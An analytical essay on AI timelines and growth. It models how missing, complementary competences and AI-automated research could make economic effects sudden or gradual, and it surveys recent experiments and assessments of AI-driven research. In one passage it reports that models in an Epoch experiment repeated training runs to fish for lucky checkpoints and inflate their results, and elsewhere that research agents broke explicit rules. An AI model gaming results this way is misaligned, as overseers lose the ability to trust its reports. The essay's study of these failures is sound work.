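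A single training method could explain both results. Trial-and-error training works wherever developers can check the outcome, so it can improve dozens of separate competences at once while leaving others behind. Intelligence would then have many parts, as Erdil thinks, but researchers would develop them in large groups, closer to what Barnett expects. The number of groups still to come would depend on how much valuable work can't be checked quickly and reliably.

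Even if agency is now arriving as a single unlock, its effect on a forecast depends on how many capabilities the forecaster thought were missing. At one unlock every three years, someone who counted two missing capabilities in 2025 would have one left and expect to wait about three years, while someone who counted eight would have seven left and expect to wait 21 years.

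## How large and how sudden the effect would be under each view

The economic effect could still be sudden even if AI lacks many competences. Suppose an economy consists of ten equal tasks that must be done in fixed proportions. Every three years AI takes over one of them at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. The table gives output per worker as a multiple of its starting level, and the average growth during the three years before each step. The last column instead uses an elasticity of substitution of one, which lets cheap tasks partly make up for scarce ones, and assumes that AI makes each task it takes over 100 times cheaper.

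| Tasks AI does | Output, fixed proportions | Growth a year, fixed proportions | Output, elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 5.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.3% | 10 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7.7% | 16 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 10% | 25 |
| 8 | 5 | 14% | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 26% | 63 |

Although AI advances at the same pace for all 27 years, growth with fixed proportions climbs from under 4% a year to 26%, and about three-quarters of the total gain comes in the last six years. With an elasticity of substitution of one, growth stays at about 17% a year throughout.

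This example helps to separate two claims Barnett made in his conversation with Erdil (Erdil and Barnett). He suggested that AI's impact has been small because "you need all of them together before they're sort of explosive". He also thought that only a few things were left, so AI was quite close. The first claim, about complementarity, could be true whether AI needed ten competences or a hundred, but the second depends on the number. Someone could therefore agree with Barnett that the effect will be abrupt but not expect it until 2060.

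### Four paths

Suppose first that AI lacks one or two competences that nearly every task requires. In the ten-task economy, AI might do one task while the other nine all require the same missing competence. Output per worker then stays at 1.1 times its starting level, perhaps for decades, and rises more than tenfold once AI gains that competence and firms adopt it. Output data would not help predict the jump, because output would be the same one year before it as twenty years before.

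If AI lacks one or two competences but this does little to limit the value of the others, most of the economic gain should already have occurred. With an elasticity of one, AI that did nine of the ten tasks would have multiplied output by 63, and doing the tenth would multiply it by only another 1.6. Official statistics show no increase close to this size, so this path is plausible only if adoption has been very slow.

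When many competences are missing and strongly complement one another, growth is modest for a long time and then speeds up, as in the fixed-proportions columns. Growth reaches 10% a year about nine years before the ninth task is automated, which gives some warning, unlike a jump that depends on one competence. The rise comes later and is steeper if each task requires several competences, because AI can have most of them and still be unable to finish most tasks.

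On the remaining path, AI lacks many competences, but each is useful without the others. Each new one then adds to output separately, so forecasters can extrapolate from present effects. This is the only one of the four paths on which a small effect so far is a good guide to the next decade.

Erdil's view is closest to the slow start followed by a rush. In his essay on timelines, he expects growth to accelerate eventually, but not by much until AI has automated much of the economy. He and Barnett therefore disagree more about when the rush will come than about whether it will. If a single training method supplied a dozen missing competences at once, the date could change too, and Erdil's path would look much like Barnett's.

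### What would spread the jump over years

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. When it was written, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The paper finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, but leaves the question open.

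AI Impacts considers an argument close to Barnett's, that a machine needs a minimum level of every relevant skill to replace a person at a job, and by the time its weakest skill reaches that level, it will be far better than people at others. AI Impacts replies that machines seldom have to replace people all at once. Drivers, for example, used computers to find their way long before computers could drive. But not every skill can be used separately like this. A computer's quick reactions don't help a human driver if the computer can't be trusted to steer.

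If a missing competence were very valuable, people would also pay to develop it while it was still expensive. AI Impacts imagines a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make one, so the first buyers would get a much better gun but hardly better value for money. Similarly, the first AI system able to do a whole job might cost almost as much as the employee. AI Impacts warns that this argument is theoretical and doesn't know how well history supports it.

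Erdil has a more specific reason to expect high costs at first. He thinks the tasks AI learns last will take the most computation, because human brains do them efficiently. He estimated that by the end of 2024 NVIDIA's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, about as many as four million human brains. Running day and night, four million brains would do the work of about 17 million full-time employees, or roughly one in 200 of the world's workers. The stock of chips has grown since, and AI may turn out to use computation more efficiently than the brain does. But if AI had gained the last competence in 2024, the supply of new chips would have limited the economic effect for years.

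Adoption also takes time, which lowers annual growth. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 58% a year if it takes five years, but 12% if it takes 20. If it takes 40 years, about as long as electric power took to transform factories, growth is 6% a year, barely above the lower threshold for transformative impact.

Differences between industries also smooth the path, but only if customers are willing to buy more of whatever has become cheap. Suppose ten equal industries each become ten times as productive, one per year, and people want the ten products in fixed proportions. Total output is then only 1.8 times its original level after five years and 5.3 times after nine. It nearly doubles in the tenth year, when the last industry catches up, so staggered progress delays the jump but does not remove it.

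### How large the gain could be

The size of the effect depends on how much work AI could take over once it had the missing competences. Erdil used an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, and put worldwide pay for such work at about $20 trillion a year. If AI did all of this work at no cost and people moved to the other 54%, output per worker would rise by a factor of at most 1 / 0.54, or 1.85, assuming the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions.

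That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about 6% a year to growth, enough to pass the 5% threshold. It could support growth of 30% a year for only a little over two years. Gaining a single missing competence that let AI do all remote work could therefore meet Barnett's lower threshold without coming near the higher one.

Growth can stay high for longer if machines do nearly everything, including building more machines. Today an economy can add factories quickly but not workers, who take about twenty years to raise. Suppose instead that each dollar's worth of machines, robots and chips produces a dollar of output a year without human help. If their owners invest 40 cents of that in new machines and a tenth of the old ones wear out each year, the stock grows by 30% a year, and output grows with it. The numbers are illustrative, but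 Erdil's prediction of explosive growth relies on this feedback. The machines would need to be good at physical work as well as computer work, which makes it harder to believe that AI lacks only one capability.

### If AI could do AI research

The strongest challenge to the many-competences view is that the number of competences AI lacks may not matter if AI can develop them itself. Suppose AI lacks eight competences and researchers add one every three years. Adding all eight would take 24 years, or 2.4 years if AI made research ten times as fast. Research ability would then be the decisive capability, even if intelligence had hundreds of parts.

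Each new competence could also speed up research on the next. If the first takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all eight arrive within six years. If each takes 80% as long, they take about 12.5 years. But research can also get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and if each competence takes 10% longer than the last, the eight take about 34 years. Progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

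AI companies are trying to create this loop, which they call recursive self-improvement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation records 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work.

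Erdil doubts that automating research would be a shortcut to the other competences. He argues that a researcher's job is messy and involves much more than writing code and thinking about results, so AI will not automate it much earlier than remote work in general. If he is right, AI would need to acquire most of the missing competences before it could do research well enough to supply the rest.

He also argues that research needs experiments, which take computation and data. A million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. If he is right that the best algorithms work only in large models, they also couldn't save computation by testing ideas on small ones.

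Erdil admits that these arguments are "not very strong". In April 2025 he gave a chance of about 10% that, within the next ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computation no more than doubled. If his arguments were wrong, he put the chance at about 50%. These figures imply that he thought his arguments had about an 80% chance of being right.

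### A country of geniuses or a country of workers

Barnett thinks AI's value will come mainly from doing ordinary jobs, rather than from the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described. He expects AI to spend most of its time organising people, maintaining things and manufacturing goods. Very little of employers' total wage bill goes to biologists or mathematicians. Erdil agreed with Barnett, and argued that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it would not suddenly produce lots of new technologies.

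One objection is that pay understates the value of research, because everyone benefits from a discovery and the discoverer collects only a little of that value. Erdil found it implausible that the gap was big enough to change the conclusion. Barnett pointed out that a company that could not collect the benefits might not devote much of its computing power to research anyway.

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities. Hanson made a similar case in a passage from *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson claims that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come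 from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than elsewhere. A reader objected, and Muehlhauser agreed, that the works Hanson cites support such claims much less strongly than he states them.

These are good arguments against expecting most of the value to come from scientific discoveries. They are weaker against automated AI research, whose main product would be AI systems that can do other jobs. Research wages could be a tiny part of the economy even if the research they fund automates the rest. Barnett could be right that the value comes from ordinary labour even if a few thousand artificial researchers made it possible to automate that labour.

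### How bottlenecks limit research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research if some of it still depended on people. (Charles Jones, who estimated the effect of weak links on the economy, is a different economist.) The calculation uses three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly a slow task holds back the rest. For the third, he mostly uses the equivalent of an elasticity of 0.5. This is close to the median of estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, though those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, not between machines.

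About two-thirds of research spending goes on people. If machines became infinitely good at everything they did, progress could speed up by at most:

1 / (⅔ × r)²

Here r is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do. If people still do all of them, the speed-up is limited to a factor of 2.25. The limit rises to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the tasks, and to 225 if it takes over nine-tenths. To reach a tenfold speed-up, Jones's standard for transformative AI, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is.

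Automating more research tasks can also make up for less productive machines. If AI took over 60% of the tasks humans do in research, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's to speed research up tenfold. At 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive. This supports the many-competences view, because superhuman skill at a few research tasks would speed research up much less than ordinary skill at most of them.

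The limit can be even lower, because some of the machines, such as telescopes and particle accelerators, do not improve when AI does. If AI can improve only half of the work that machines do, even infinite intelligence in that half speeds research up by just 44%. Jones adds that the economy then imposes a "double bottleneck", because faster research in some fields raises total output only slowly if other industries lag behind.

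AI research falls between pure mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, and fields that depend heavily on experiments. Much of it is writing code, which AI does well, but even a clever idea may take weeks to test on thousands of chips.

### What AI researchers can do so far

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each of the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

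The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas close to the human researchers', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats. They also broke explicit rules, including a length limit, and left more than half the money unspent.

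The human authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The failures are also familiar from other work. Abandoning a dead end and judging when a job is finished matter as much to an office manager as to a scientist. This supports Erdil's suspicion that research needs the same missing competences as everything else.

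*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that measured success more exactly. Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours of computing but not the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

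Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory would therefore need people to check everything, which would use up much of the time automation is supposed to save.

Newer models did better but still fell short, even though the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory. Fable 5.1 started to do the same but stopped after several experiments had disappointing results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

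The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human method was chosen after it had succeeded, and most new methods people try also fail. The results still show that these models could not run a research programme alone, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since.

### A faster laboratory without an automatic researcher

AI may already be speeding up research that people direct. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main conclusions of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz calculates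 that if the trend continues, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The assessment is compatible with the failed research projects, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal with AI doing the engineering and people supplying the judgement, before AI can run a project alone. In the ten-task economy, a doubling corresponds to AI doing five of the tasks. As AI took over the sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth tasks, research would speed up to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times its original pace. Progress would be steady unless one of the remaining tasks was much harder than the others.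 If choosing what to investigate takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI never learns to do it, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. On Erdil's argument about computation, he argues that a doubling without any shortage of computation rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that computation could still become the limit later.

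A rough calculation supports this. If progress depends equally on research work and computation, with the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy, unlimited research work could make progress only 1.35 times as fast. If AI caused at least half of a doubling in speed, it made progress at least about 1.5 times as fast, which is above that limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 2, which allows this speed-up but not another large one. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would have made progress only about 1.15 times as fast, which is possible even at an elasticity of 0.3.

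AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that AI research may have other bottlenecks, which nobody has noticed because they are not yet holding anything back. This is Erdil's argument about hidden weaknesses, applied to research.

### What observers would see early

National output would be a poor early indicator on most of these paths. Firms that already use AI heavily would again show more.

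| Missing competences | Complementarity | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Strong | Output hardly changes, and people in very different jobs give AI the same kind of help. Crude versions of the missing competence improve results in many fields at once. |
| Few | Weak | Firms that use AI throughout already produce far more, and other firms catch up as they copy them. |
| Many | Strong | Each new model raises output at heavy users by more than the last. People crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, which differ between occupations, and their pay for those tasks rises. |
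| Many | Weak | Each new competence raises output in the work that uses it, without waiting for the others. Total gains grow roughly in step with the number of competences. |

The signs of automated research would appear first inside AI companies. Agents would begin to produce papers that experts accepted without knowing which ideas had come from people, and researchers would spend less time choosing projects and checking results. AI systems would also gain new competences faster in areas that developers had not singled out for training. A shortage of chips could still follow, and observers could check for its effect by watching whether progress keeps accelerating when a company's computing power grows no faster than before.
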